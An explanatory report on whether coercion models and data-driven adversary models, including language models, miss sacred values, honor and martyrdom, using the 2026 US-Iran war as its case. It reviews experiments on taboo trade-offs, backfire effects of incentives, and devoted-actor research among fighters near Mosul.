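# Sacred values, honor and martyrdom in data-driven models of adversaries

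## What an adversary model predicts, and what critics say it misses

An adversary model is any explicit method, from an equation to a language model, that predicts how an opponent will respond to one's actions. Governments use such models to judge whether a threat, a bribe or an attack will change an opponent's behavior. A data-driven model is one fitted to records of past behavior or to text. Critics say these models predict poorly when opponents are defending something they will not trade, responding to an insult, or treating death as a victory.

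A remark from February 2026 shows the reasoning the critics have in mind. As the United States massed forces near Iran, its envoy Steve Witkoff told Fox News that President Trump was "curious" why Tehran had not "capitulated", though he said he did not want to use that word, according to Reuters' *Trump curious why Iran has not 'capitulated' amid US military buildup* (2026). Washington wanted Iran to hand over its enriched uranium, stop supporting militants abroad and accept limits on its missiles. Iran offered some nuclear curbs in return for sanctions relief and refused to discuss the rest. Fox recorded the interview on 19 February, according to RFE/RL's *Witkoff Says Trump 'Curious' Why Iran Hasn't 'Capitulated'*, and on the same day Trump gave Tehran 10 to 15 days to make a deal or face "really bad things", according to Oelofse and Ford's DW report *Iran* (2026). Iran's foreign minister,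 Abbas Araghchi, answered Witkoff in writing: "Because we are IRANIAN." The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February, and in December the two sides were still exchanging strikes while talks stalled, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026).

### The calculation behind the question

Trump's curiosity makes sense if one expects a certain calculation in Tehran. Mueller (2007), in *The Essence of Coercive Air Power*, a primer for military strategists, defines coercion as making the choice one wants look more attractive to the opponent than the alternative. In its simplest form, the target gives in when

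p × C > V

Here p is the target's estimate of the chance that refusal will be punished, C is the harm the punishment would do to it, and V is the value of what it would have to give up. If p is 0.8, C is 100 and V is 50, in whatever units the target uses, the expected punishment is 0.8 × 100 = 80. That is more than 50, so the target yields. With the same C and V, it would yield at any p above 50/100, or 0.5. Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, worked with a threshold of this kind in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). He used the term "critical risk" for the probability of an American nuclear strike at which Soviet leaders would be indifferent between waiting and striking first.

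The inequality implies that a coercer whose threats are hard to believe can compensate by making them more severe, since a one-in-ten chance of losing 800 weighs as much as an eight-in-ten chance of losing 100. It also implies that a reward for complying works like a punishment for refusing. If p is only 0.4, a threatened punishment of 100 is worth 40 and fails against a stake of 50, but adding a reward of 20 should be enough to secure compliance. Mueller accepts both points and adds that a large enough threat should work even on a government that reasons rather badly, because it will outweigh the errors.

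The political scientist Robert Pape uses a fuller version. In Pape (1996), in *Bombing to Win*, a study of 33 strategic air campaigns, coercion can also work on the target's hope of success. Pape writes the value of resisting as

R = B × p(B) − C × p(C)

where B is the benefit of holding out, p(B) the chance of actually securing it, and C and p(C) the cost and its probability. The target concedes when R falls below zero. The simple rule above is the special case in which resistance is sure to preserve the stake, so that p(B) is 1. Now take a weak threat, 0.3 × 100 = 30, against a benefit of 50. R is 20 and the target holds out. If the attacker wrecks the target's military plan, so that p(B) drops to 0.4, R becomes 20 − 30 = −10 and the target concedes, though the threatened punishment is the same as before. Pape calls this second route denial, and he found that it was what worked in conventional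 war. Punishing civilians rarely did.

The critics' objection concerns the numbers themselves. Perhaps the stake has no price. A target with a V of 500 is merely expensive to coerce, and a threat worth 560 should move it. A target that refuses to put the stake on the same scale as money or damage gives the modeler no V to enter, and raising C achieves nothing. Such a stake is a sacred value, a value that its holders refuse to trade for material goods. Araghchi spoke in these terms during the war when he said that Iran's dignity was "not for sale", in remarks that Kurdistan24's *Iranian Foreign Minister Rejects US Calls for 'Unconditional Surrender'* carried. (A hard bargainer holding out for a better offer would say the same thing, so the words alone settle little.)

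Punishment may also raise the value of what the target is being pressed to give up. Suppose V starts at 50 and grows by half of whatever punishment the target expects. A threat worth 80 would have outweighed the original stake, but it raises V to 90, so the target holds out. In this case a threat above 100 would still succeed. But if each unit of punishment adds one unit or more to V, no threat is large enough, and if it adds more than one, every further strike moves the target away from surrender. How steeply V rises therefore matters a great deal for policy, and the general claim that bombing "stiffens resolve" doesn't specify it. Martyrdom, a death that a community honors as a victory or a witness to the faith, would instead lower C by turning part of the cost into a gain. Manara Magazine's *The War Against Iran* (2026) argues along both lines, that beliefs about sacrifice among Iran's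 leaders complicate American coercive calculations and that even successful strikes could harden them.

Iran's refusal in February fits these accounts, but it also fits the ordinary rule with different inputs. *Trump wonders why Iran won't 'capitulate' on its nuclear program*, by Al Lawati and Ebrahim, reports that experts who spoke to CNN thought Tehran was betting on Trump's aversion to war. If Tehran put the chance of attack at 0.4, its expected loss from refusing was 40, less than the stake of 50, so refusing was sensible even though the estimate was wrong. The column *Iran and the chimera of capitulation* adds a reason for such a bet: Tehran remembers the Americans leaving Vietnam, and leaving Beirut after the bombings of 1983. A threat must also be conditional, so that complying lowers the risk of attack. Danny Citrinowicz, an Israeli researcher on Iran, told CNN that in Tehran's view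 giving up the nuclear program would expose the country to further coercion and possible attack. If Iran's leaders expected a 0.5 chance of attack even after complying, refusal would add only 0.3 to the risk, or 30 in expected loss, which is again less than the stake of 50. Neither explanation requires a sacred value, and a single refusal cannot show which account is right.

### Four families of model

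Game-theoretic models come closest to the inequality. The analyst lists the players, their options and how much each values every outcome, then works out what each would do if it reasoned well and expected the others to do the same. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), the text of a 1959 lecture, describes a victim who can resist or comply and a threatener who can accept or punish. Much of the analysis concerns the threatener's difficulty, which is that punishing usually hurts the threatener too and the victim knows this. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* lets the coercer choose how much to demand, and larger demands carry a greater risk of war. In that model, Washington's long list of demands in February is itself a reason to expect refusal. Analysts usually rely on their own judgment to set the payoffs, and Ellsberg conceded that because payoffs are subjective,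 successful blackmail is an art.

Statistical models start from past cases. A researcher codes each case for features such as the balance of forces, the size of the demand and the type of government, and a fitting procedure finds the weights that best reproduce the outcomes. The fitted model then turns the features of a new case into a probability. Its weakness is that it gives no weight to a motive nobody coded. Cases can also be scarce. Pape had only 33 strategic air campaigns from the whole twentieth century to learn from.

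In a simulation, the analyst writes rules for many artificial actors and runs them on a computer. The analyst might create a thousand commanders, give each a level of loss at which he stops fighting, and have each surrender lower the resolve of neighboring commanders. The forecast is the share of several thousand runs that end in collapse. Simulations can show how a few stubborn units hold a front together, which a single equation for "the adversary" cannot, but the results still depend on the analyst's rules.

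Language models are the newest kind of adversary model. An analyst can instruct one to answer as Iran's Supreme National Security Council would, or ask for the probability that Tehran will accept given terms. Nobody has to write down payoffs or rules, and whatever the model produces about pride or martyrdom comes from its training and the prompt. The New Arab describes American military command using language models during the Iran war for tasks other than predicting Tehran's response. The models, reportedly including Anthropic's Claude, processed intelligence and recommended which targets to hit first.

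### Scoring a forecast

Comparing models from such different families requires a common output, such as a probability. A rough starting point is a historical figure from an earlier study cited by Pape, in which 24 percent of compellent threats (those meant to make an opponent do something or stop doing it) succeeded. Threats meant only to deter succeeded 63 percent of the time, though Pape cautions that the two samples are not comparable.

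In a hypothetical set of 100 compellent threats, 24 succeed. One forecaster trusts threats and gives each a 0.8 chance of success. A second knows the historical rate and gives each a 0.24 chance. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, so the second forecaster is perfectly calibrated and the first is badly off. The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. For one failed threat, the first forecaster scores 0.8², or 0.64, and the second scores 0.24², or about 0.06. Over all 100 threats, they average about 0.50 and 0.18.

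A third forecaster can tell the cases apart, giving a probability of 0.7 to the 24 threats that go on to succeed and 0.1 to the 76 that fail. This forecaster is less well calibrated than the second, because every threat given a 70 percent chance succeeded, yet the Brier score is about 0.03. A forecaster who knows only the average can be well calibrated. If attention to honor or sacred values is useful to a forecaster, it should help to separate the adversaries who will yield from those who will not. A single case such as Iran in 2026 can count against a forecaster who was very sure, but establishing calibration takes many forecasts.

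### The charge, in five claims

The critics' case reached a wide public in the war's first weeks through a New York Times essay by Yonatan Touval, published in March 2026 and reposted by Peace & Planet News. Touval wrote that the systems behind the campaign are "trained on behavior, not on meaning", and argued that they could find a man but could not tell what his death would mean to a nation. A reply the next day, *The Wrong Century for Understanding War* (2026), objected that four weeks was too early to judge what a war means. In *Why the Strong Lose and the Weak Become Strong*, the anthropologist Scott Atran (2026) made an academic version of the critics' case. He wrote that strategies of overwhelming force assume that adversaries who survive will "respond to coercion in proportion to material loss", but that inflicting losses can deepen resistance where sacred values are at stake. Iran's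 Revolutionary Guards have made a similar argument. In *AI failed in enemy's war against Iran* (2026), the Iranian state outlet Press TV reported that a Guards spokesman said in August that American AI had failed against the country's ideological cohesion and national resolve.

Part of this criticism may be misdirected. The AI systems in the campaign selected targets, and the former State Department official Steven Feldstein told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that they do not address whether more and faster strikes bring victory. If he is right, no data-driven model wrongly predicted Iran's surrender; the leaders came to expect it on their own. In 1960 Ellsberg had complained of policymakers who reject abstract models as too simple and then decide by much cruder ones that they never write down. He claimed only that his own scheme was "a machine for asking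 useful questions".

The charge also runs together several claims that can be true or false separately.

1. Such motives exist, and they differ from strong ordinary preferences. A person with a very high price sells when the offer is high enough; a person with a sacred value should refuse at any price, or grow angrier as the price rises. February's evidence was mixed on this. Sanam Vakil of the think tank Chatham House told Al Lawati and Ebrahim that zero enrichment was a red line for Tehran, but that the regime could survive a lesser compromise if it brought clear economic or strategic gains.

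2. They move events that matter, beyond what people tell interviewers. Atran grants that only a minority of Iranians seem to share the regime's most sacred commitments, and argues that a small committed core can set strategy for everyone else. He also lists bombing campaigns that failed to break a people, among them the Blitz and the bombing of North Korea. Pape explains many such failures without any appeal to devotion: conventional bombs do too little damage, measured against what a modern state can bear. He also has cases on the other side, such as the American bombing of North Vietnam in 1972, which he counts as a success.

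3. Models omit them. Pape says openly that he leaves psychological and domestic political factors outside his theory. The game theorist has a ready answer, which is that a payoff can include honor or salvation as easily as oil. Atran's rejoinder is that devoted actors, people fused with a group whose cause they hold sacred, break the rules that payoffs must obey. One of these is transitivity: whoever prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Without it, no consistent set of numbers describes the choices.

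4. The omission makes forecasts err in a known direction. Models that leave out devotion should predict surrender too often, and the threats they rate at 80 percent should succeed much less often than that. If forecasters overrate an enemy's devotion about as often as they underrate it, there is no standard correction to apply.

5. Representing the motives would improve forecasts. This could fail even if the other four hold, because a motive that nobody can measure before the fighting starts is of no use to a forecaster. Atran (2021), writing in *Science*, recalls that in 2014, after the Islamic State routed Iraqi forces that Washington had backed, President Obama endorsed an intelligence assessment that called predicting the will to fight "an imponderable". Atran thinks that view wrong. The way to find out is to add a measure of devotion to a model and see whether its Brier score falls on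 cases the modeler has not yet seen.

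## Sacred values and offers that backfire

Psychologists studying refusals to trade at first wrote more about forests and endangered species than about war. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) gave the name "protected values" to values that resist trade-offs with other values, particularly economic ones. They proposed that such values come from rules about actions, so a person with a protected value for old-growth forest objects to taking part in destroying it, not just to its loss.

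This explains some odd answers that Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, collect from earlier studies. People with a protected value for forests say they should not buy stock in a logging company even if the purchase would change nothing. They tend to call the loss of a small forest as bad as the loss of a large one. They are also less willing than other people to destroy one forest to save several. Someone who just liked forests very much would care how much forest was lost and would accept the trade that saved more.

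In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) define a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as having "infinite or transcendental significance", so that comparing it with ordinary goods is itself an offense. Such values need not be religious. The paper's examples include racial equality for liberals and individual autonomy for libertarians. In *Taboo Trade-offs*, Fiske and Tetlock observe that people asked to put a price on their children or their loyalty to their country find the question morally offensive as well as hard to answer, since naming any price would mean failing as a parent or a patriot.

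### Routine, taboo and tragic trade-offs

Tetlock and his coauthors sort trade-offs by whether each side is an ordinary good or a sacred value. A routine trade-off sets one ordinary good against another, such as money for a house. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary good, such as money for a vote or for the right to adopt an orphan. A tragic trade-off sets one sacred value against another, such as one child's life against another child's.

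People differ in which trades they consider taboo. In one experiment, students from campus political groups rated their outrage at various transactions on a seven-point scale. Taboo trades averaged 4.48 and routine ones 2.68, but libertarians were hardly bothered by either, and socialists disliked even some of the routine ones. An analyst therefore cannot infer an adversary's taboos from what would offend people at home.

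In a second experiment, Tetlock and colleagues found that people judge taboo and tragic choices differently. They had 228 people read about a hospital director. In the taboo version, he could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant to save Johnny, a five-year-old, or on equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, he had one liver and had to choose which of two dying boys would get it. Some participants read that he decided quickly, and others that he agonized.

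When he thought for a long time and then chose the hospital's budget, outrage averaged 5.71 out of 7. It averaged 1.51 when he saved Johnny at once and 3.43 when he saved him after long thought, so readers objected to the deliberation itself. In the tragic version, long thought lowered average outrage from 4.37 to 3.18. If the same holds in diplomacy, a leader can lose standing at home by being seen to consider a cash offer, even if he then rejects it, and may have good reason to refuse before hearing the terms.

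### Telling a sacred value from its neighbors

Surveys usually measure sacred values with a single question. Baron and Spranca's version asks how the respondent feels about giving something up and offers four answers: it definitely should happen, I do not object, it is acceptable if the benefits are great enough, or it should not happen however great the benefits. Researchers count respondents as holding a sacred value only if they choose the last answer. They treat the third answer as a strong preference.

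Moral convictions are harder to separate from sacred values. *Why True Believers Make the Ultimate Sacrifice* (Martel, Buhrmester and colleagues, 2021) defines a moral conviction as a personal sense of right and wrong that doesn't depend on authority or convention, whereas a sacred value in theory comes from the community. An American who opposes torture while most of his neighbors accept it has a moral conviction. But in the paper's six surveys about gun rights and abortion, scores on the two measures correlated at between 0.53 and 0.72, where 1 is a perfect correlation. In the one Spanish sample, the questions for both loaded on the same statistical factor. A survey that finds sacred values will therefore pick up many moral convictions too.

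Baron and Leshner note that negotiators often feign protected values as a ploy. One way to test for this is to split respondents at random and offer one group more than the other. The better offer should reduce opposition among people who merely have a high price, but it may anger people with a sacred value, because the payment makes the taboo more obvious. The finding that material incentives can increase opposition to a deal over a sacred value is called the backfire effect. Someone bluffing might also feign extra anger when offered money, but respondents have little to gain by doing so in a survey where they see only one version of the deal and can't win any money.

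### Settlers, refugees and students

The best-known test of this kind is *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007). The researchers placed experiments inside surveys of 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees, and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All the respondents opposed the compromises in question. The researchers called those who ruled out any trade, however much their people would gain, "moral absolutists". They made up 46 percent of the settlers (on giving up part of the Land of Israel), 54 percent of the students (on both Jerusalem and the right of return) and about 80 percent of the refugees (on the right of return).

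Each respondent read one version of a hypothetical peace deal, assigned at random. A third saw the compromise alone, a third saw it with an added benefit, and a third saw it with a concession by the other side over something that side held sacred. Each group had two sets of deals.

| Respondents | Bare deal | Added benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students 1 | Palestinians recognize the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel; two states | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for 10 years | Israel recognizes the Palestinians' right to a state and apologizes for wrongs done to them |
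| Students 2 | Two states; Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel declares that it gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Settlers 1 | Israel leaves 99% of the West Bank and absorbs no refugees | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
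| Settlers 2 | Israel recognizes the legitimacy of the right of return but absorbs no refugees; two states | Israelis live in peace and prosperity, free of war and terrorism | Palestinians recognize the Jewish people's right to the Land of Israel |
| Refugees 1 | Palestinians give up the right of return; two states | The US and EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
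| Refugees 2 | Palestinians recognize the Jewish people's right to Israel; refugees settle only in Palestine | Palestinians live in peace and prosperity, free of Israeli violence | Israel recognizes the historic legitimacy of the right of return |

The researchers designed the concessions in the last column to add no material benefit. In the first settler deal, for example, Israel absorbs no refugees whether or not Palestinians renounce the claim.

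Respondents then reported their anger and disgust and how much violent opposition they expected or supported. Students and settlers without a sacred value were less angry and less inclined to violence when a deal included the added benefit, as a bargaining model predicts, but absolutists were angrier and more inclined to violence. This happened in all four experiments with students and settlers, and absolutist refugees reacted the same way. Non-cash benefits could also backfire. Settlers who held the land sacred were more hostile to a deal when it promised an end to war and terrorism.

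Symbolic concessions reduced hostility among absolutists. For students, the odds of intense anger and disgust fell to 0.52 of their former level, which would reduce the share of a group feeling intense anger from half to about a third. For refugees, the odds of feeling joy at news of a suicide attack fell by about the same factor. For settlers, the odds of intense support for violence fell to a quarter of their former level, which would reduce the share strongly supporting violence from half to a fifth. Ginges and colleagues report lower support for violence among settlers and refugees but not among students, and one of the settler results was only marginal.

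The researchers found that a concession did not make respondents more confident that the deal would succeed, which suggests that its effect had another cause. They assigned the deals at random, so the added benefit did cause the extra anger. But their design cannot show why absolutists react as they do, because the researchers could not randomly assign sacred values, and absolutists may differ from their neighbors in other ways, such as religiosity, that account for the response.

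The paper also quotes two men closer to power. Ghazi Hamad, then a spokesman for the Hamas-led government, said in 2006 that Israel should apologize for 1948, after which the sides could negotiate over the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a retired Israeli general, said Israel could make a deal once it felt that Hamas had recognized its right to exist as a Jewish state. Both men wanted a verbal concession first, as the experiments would predict, but asking the other side to move first is also ordinary bargaining.

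### Iran's nuclear program

In *Emerging sacred values*, Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues (2009) asked whether a government program could become sacred within a few years, as land and Jerusalem have been to many people for a very long time. They surveyed 75 Iranians online, in English. Half read a deal in which Iran gives up its nuclear program and the United States drastically reduces its military aid to Israel. The other half read the same deal with an added $40 billion from the European Union. Only eight respondents held the program sacred, and they predicted far more anger at the deal that included the money.

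In a much larger follow-up, *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010) surveyed 1,997 Iranians in Farsi, 1,418 about nuclear energy and 579 about nuclear weapons. Of Baron and Spranca's four answers, 14 percent of respondents chose the absolute one for energy and 13 percent for weapons. In the basic deal, Iran and Israel would both give up their programs and surrender their facilities to the United Nations. A second version added $40 billion for Iran, and a third added a threat of further sanctions if Iran refused. Respondents rated, on six-point scales, how much they would approve of the deal, how angry it would make the Iranian people, and how misleading it was.

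In the energy survey, people with a sacred value approved less and predicted more anger when the deal came with a reward or a threat. The result held when the researchers allowed for suspicion that the deal was a trick. Everyone else was unmoved. The $40 billion didn't win over the other 86 percent, which is a less familiar finding than the backfire and perhaps as useful to a negotiator. (It came to a little over $500 per Iranian.)

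The threat matters most for this report's question, and the paper's evidence on it is weaker than the abstract suggests. The reward and threat groups did not differ significantly, so Dehghani and colleagues merged them and compared the result with the basic deal. They describe their finding as the first demonstration that disincentives backfire, but they give no separate test of the threat. The effect was also modest. The fall in approval was significant at the usual threshold only on a one-tailed test. A rough calculation from their statistics puts the rise in predicted anger at about 0.4 standard deviations, compared with 4.65 in the study with eight believers. The 0.4 figure is much more credible.

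The weapons survey showed no backfire. The researchers suggest that Iranians connect nuclear energy more closely than weapons with sovereignty, respect and religious duty, and their respondents rated energy higher on all three. But only 75 people in the weapons survey held weapons sacred, too few to detect a modest effect reliably, and the difference between the energy and weapons patterns did not reach statistical significance. The null result may reflect a real difference between the two issues or just a smaller sample.

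The sample did not represent Iran as a whole. The researchers recruited through email lists and websites, and 83 percent of respondents were men, three-quarters had a degree and many lived abroad. The share who treated the issue as sacred was 15 percent inside Iran and 10 percent outside. Within Iran, it was 18 percent in more rural provinces and 13 percent in urban areas such as Tehran. A representative survey at the time would probably have found somewhat more than this sample's 14 percent. The figure is also sixteen years old, and there has been a war since.

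Dehghani and his coauthors also cite Iran's behavior as sanctions tightened, when it enriched more uranium and announced new sites. That sequence is weak evidence, because a growing program also gives other governments a reason to impose sanctions.

### Are the values only "pseudo-sacred"?

Tetlock himself made much of the case against taking such refusals at face value. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people who are outraged by a taboo trade-off often go along with it once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. For example, weighing equipment against a child's life in the hospital director's budget sounds monstrous, but describing the equipment by the number of patients it will save makes the choice one between lives. On this view the values are "pseudo-sacred", because people sincerely say they will never trade them and then do so when the trade is worded acceptably.

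Baron and Leshner tested how firmly people hold sacred values. In their first experiment, 50 students judged actions such as buying clothes made by children or cutting down an old-growth forest, and called 57 percent of them unacceptable whatever the benefit. The interviewer then asked them to imagine a benefit that would justify each action they had rejected, and they could do so about half the time. In a later experiment, a similar challenge reduced the share of these absolute judgments from 48 to 34 percent, while answers that nobody challenged did not change.

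Risk had a stronger effect. Another group judged a genetically engineered wheat that might kill a few people or wipe out a species. Even when respondents had said that no chance of harm was acceptable, or that the wheat was unacceptable even without harm, they approved it 43 percent of the time if the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million. When the chance of harm was one in ten, they approved it less than 8 percent of the time. Baron and Leshner concluded that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". If respondents had placed infinite value on avoiding the harm, they would have rejected the wheat at any level of risk, since even a tiny chance of an infinite loss outweighs any finite gain.

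Their figures also support a more cautious reading. Only about one in ten protected answers changed in the first experiment, and roughly seven in ten survived the challenge in the later one. The authors say their results have no bearing on how people actually behave. Wording also seems to sway some people less than others. In a study of environmental choices, *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, people with strong protected values gave the same answers whether the outcomes were described as gains or as losses, while those with few such values changed theirs.

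The field researchers' main reply is that they surveyed different people. *Reframing Sacred Values*, by Atran and Axelrod, contrasts their random surveys of people living in the conflict with the usual samples of American college student volunteers. A settler deciding about the West Bank may stand to lose his house, while a student in Philadelphia loses nothing by changing his mind about tuna fishing. Ginges and his coauthors make the same point, but they do not claim that sacred values are infinite. They expected people to trade one sacred value for another, and the success of symbolic concessions depends on such trades.

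That narrows the dispute to whether large enough material benefits can have the same effect. *Sacred versus Pseudo-Sacred Values* (2017) argues that they must, because most research has used low stakes and nobody can commit unlimited resources to every sacred cause. The field experiments do not refute this. Each compared a deal with no payment to a deal with one fixed benefit, so they can't show whether anger keeps rising as the payment grows or subsides at some very large sum. The payments were also hypothetical.

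The two bodies of work conflict less than their labels suggest. Baron and Leshner's subjects compromised when the violation was small or unlikely. The peace deals required giving up 99 percent of the West Bank or all of East Jerusalem, and the Iranian deals required giving up the whole nuclear program. Someone might refuse any sum to give up something sacred entirely and still accept a vague clause, a partial limit or a small risk to it. Iran's mix of partial nuclear offers and red lines in February 2026 looked rather like this.

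Independent replication so far covers only part of the claim, and more would help. Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* notes that the first Iranian result matched studies of Israelis and Palestinians and of Indonesians. But overlapping teams ran all of these studies, so a shared habit of design or analysis could have affected every result. At the University of Zurich, Hanselmann and Tanner tested a related idea with a different measure of sacred values in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*. They found that the difficulty of a choice and the bad feeling it causes do not go together. A sacred value can make a choice easier by ruling out an option, and the choice can still be unpleasant. This finding supports the existence of the taboo, but the study doesn't test whether a bigger offer hardens opposition.

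Another part of the theory, the claim that people with protected values ignore quantities, has proved less stable. *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* examined this claim using two ways of asking, and only one reproduced the earlier results. If the method of asking can change that finding, it might change the backfire effect too.

### What a forecaster can take from this

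The offer most likely to harden a position is an explicit payment for giving up the sacred thing itself, made publicly by the opponent or its allies. An explicit threat may do the same, though there is less evidence for this. Atran (2025) goes much further in *What Sustains Wars*, describing people with sacred values and a strong bond to their group as "impervious to deterrence or exit strategies". These experiments do not establish that, because they measured anger, approval and support for violence in response to hypothetical deals. A forecaster can use them to decide which way to adjust a prediction, but not by how much.

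The offers most likely to soften a position require the other side to compromise something it holds sacred, by apologizing, granting recognition or renouncing a claim. Even these offers only made opponents less hostile. A forecaster who learns that Washington has added an apology to its terms should expect less anger from absolutists, but should not on that basis expect them to sign. Money can be part of an offer if it carries a different meaning. Dehghani and his coauthors mention payments offered as reparation, though their own example shows the difficulty, since Israel at first rejected German aid despite Israel's dire finances.

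A potential loss may also persuade some people when it threatens another value they cherish. An Israeli experiment reported in *Current and Future Costs of Intractable Conflicts* found that a warning about future harm to the country's democracy could shift the attitudes of non-religious Israelis. Such a warning resembles a tragic trade-off more than a fine, because it sets one political value against another.

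How much a sacred value changes a forecast depends on how many people hold it and what positions they occupy. If a payment angers absolutists as much as it pleases everyone else, it will backfire on average in a population like the refugees, where 80 percent are absolutists, and help slightly among the settlers, where 46 percent are. In Iran, if an offer angered the 14 percent who are absolutists and affected nobody else, average anger would rise by about 0.06 standard deviations, which would be hard to detect in an opinion poll.

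If any member of a twelve-person council could block a deal, and each had an independent 14 percent chance of holding the program sacred, the chance that at least one did would be about 84 percent. The true chance could well have been higher, because officials are not a random sample of the public, and in the 2010 survey the people who held the program sacred felt closer to the regime than those who did not.

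## Devoted actors: who will fight and die for a cause

Many people who would be furious at a peace deal would never risk their lives to stop it. To explain who would, Atran and his colleagues combine sacred values with identity fusion, a felt oneness of the self with a group or cause. Most people who identify with a country or a team still think of themselves as one member among many. According to *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever* (Bautista, Fregenal and colleagues, 2025), fused people feel that they and the group strengthen each other, which gives them a sense of invulnerability.

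The original test of fusion is a row of drawings. In each one, a small circle stands for "me" and a large circle, marked with a flag or emblem, stands for the group. The circles are apart in the first drawing and overlap more in each one that follows, until the small circle is entirely inside the large one. Only people who pick the last drawing count as fused, because in earlier studies they behaved differently from everyone else. In a computer version, respondents drag the small circle to where they think it belongs, and the program scores the overlap from 0 to 1.

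The verbal scale has seven statements, such as "I am one with my country" and "I make my country strong". Respondents rate their agreement with each from 0 to 6, and researchers average the ratings. Researchers can substitute a cause for the country in any of these tests, and the choice matters.

### The hypothesis

Atran (2016), in *The Devoted Actor*, proposes that devoted actors, who are fused with a group and hold its cause sacred, will kill and die for it with little regard for the likely risks and rewards. He argues that a sacred value is not enough by itself, because people act on it mainly through a group they feel bound to. He also gives an evolutionary reason to expect such people: a weak group attacked by a strong one may survive only if enough of its members fight regardless of their chances of winning.

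The hypothesis can be written as an equation for a person's willingness to sacrifice, W:

W = a + b × F + c × S + d × F × S

A person's willingness to fight and die for a cause can be scored as a + bF + cS + dFS, where F is 1 for a person fused with their group and S is 1 for a person who holds the cause sacred, and each is 0 otherwise. Suppose a, b and c are all 1. If d is 0, the effects of fusion and the sacred value add up, and a person with both scores 3. The devoted-actor hypothesis holds that d is positive. If d is 1.5, the same person scores 4.5. If d is positive, a modeler who leaves it out will underrate the people who fight hardest.

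*The devoted actor's will to fight* (Gómez and Atran, 2017) tested this on 816 Spaniards. About 22 percent were fused with Spain, and 24 percent said that no sum of money would make them give up their position on democracy. The researchers randomly assigned participants to write about either the 2004 Madrid train bombings or something unrelated. Everyone then rated from 0 to 6 how willing they were to lose their job, go to jail, use violence, let their children suffer physical punishment or die for democracy. The highest scores came from people who were fused, held democracy sacred and had just written about the bombings. So d was positive under threat, but the effect was small, with the interaction accounting for about 2 percent of the variation that the other factors left unexplained.

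### Fighters near Mosul

The best-known evidence comes from Iraq. In early 2015 the team interviewed captured fighters of the Islamic State (ISIS) and members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), a secular Marxist group that was fighting ISIS. The team drew ideas from these interviews, but there were too few for statistics. A year later the team returned to the same front and interviewed 56 men who had fought ISIS for the village of Kudilah, at the start of the campaign to retake Mosul. About ninety ISIS fighters had faced several hundred opponents there, and more than half of the ninety died, including over a dozen suicide attackers. The statistics cover only the 56 men who fought against ISIS: 19 Peshmerga (soldiers of Iraq's Kurdish regional government), 17 Kurds in the Iraqi army and 20 Sunni Arab militiamen.

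The interviewers asked each man whether, for the values he held sacred, he would die, let his family suffer, kill civilians, carry out a suicide attack, or torture women and children who might have crucial intelligence. Each yes counted as one point. The Peshmerga averaged 2.6 out of 5, the army Kurds 1.8 and the militiamen 1.7.

These five answers do not measure one thing very well. Their internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) was 0.55, and researchers commonly want at least 0.7. Atran's 2025 review calls the sacrifice scales in all the team's studies reliable, which overstates the reliability of this one. The content of the questions is also a problem, because a soldier who would die at his post but would never harm a civilian scores low.

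All 56 men counted as devoted actors, since each was fused with some group that shared a value he held sacred. The study therefore could not test whether devoted actors will sacrifice more than other soldiers. It could only ask which devoted actors would go furthest. For this the interviewers set each man's most important values against his most important groups and had him choose between them. At least once, 86 percent chose a value over a group, and 59 percent chose a value over their own family. The men who did so were willing to make more sacrifices. Most Spaniards who took a similar test online chose their family, but those who chose the value were again readier for sacrifice. Part of this link is built into the questions, because letting one's family suffer was itself one of the five sacrifices in Iraq. (The Spaniards' values were also rather different. Among those who put a value above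 family, about a third had named love.)

The responses of the Kurds in the Iraqi army may be more useful to a forecaster than the averages. All 17 were fused with their own group, but only 12 percent were fused with the Iraqi people, and none picked a unified Iraq as the most important value. Nearly nine in ten picked either an independent Kurdistan or "Kurdeity", meaning Kurdish language, heritage and land. A forecaster who counted them only as devoted Iraqi soldiers might have expected them to defend Baghdad as fiercely as a Kurdish village. An adversary model therefore needs to record what fighters are willing to fight for.

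To compare fighters' stated willingness to sacrifice with their behavior, Gómez and Atran looked at who had been wounded in battle. Sixty-three percent of the Peshmerga had been wounded, as had 47 percent of the army Kurds and 45 percent of the militiamen, the same order as their sacrifice scores. Wounded men also expressed more willingness to sacrifice than unwounded men, but the paper doesn't report the size of the difference. Wounds are a rough measure of devotion, since they also depend on luck and on where a commander sends his men. Being wounded may also increase devotion rather than reflect it. The interviewers could reach only men who had survived and had not deserted.

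### Spiritual and physical strength

During the 2015 interviews, the team brought a tablet task in which a fighter adjusts the size and muscles of two male figures to show how strong two groups are. The ISIS and PKK fighters dismissed it and said that what counted was *ruhi bi ghiyrat*, roughly "spirituality with bravery", meaning the strength of their belief in what they were fighting for. The researchers named this quality spiritual formidability. It need not involve religion, and the secular PKK valued it as much as ISIS did.

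In 2016 the fighters used the figures to rate both kinds of strength from 0 to 100. On average they rated their own side 32 and ISIS 50 for physical strength, and their own side 86 and ISIS 88 for spiritual strength. When they ranked several groups, they put the United States high in physical strength and low in spiritual strength, and ISIS the other way around.

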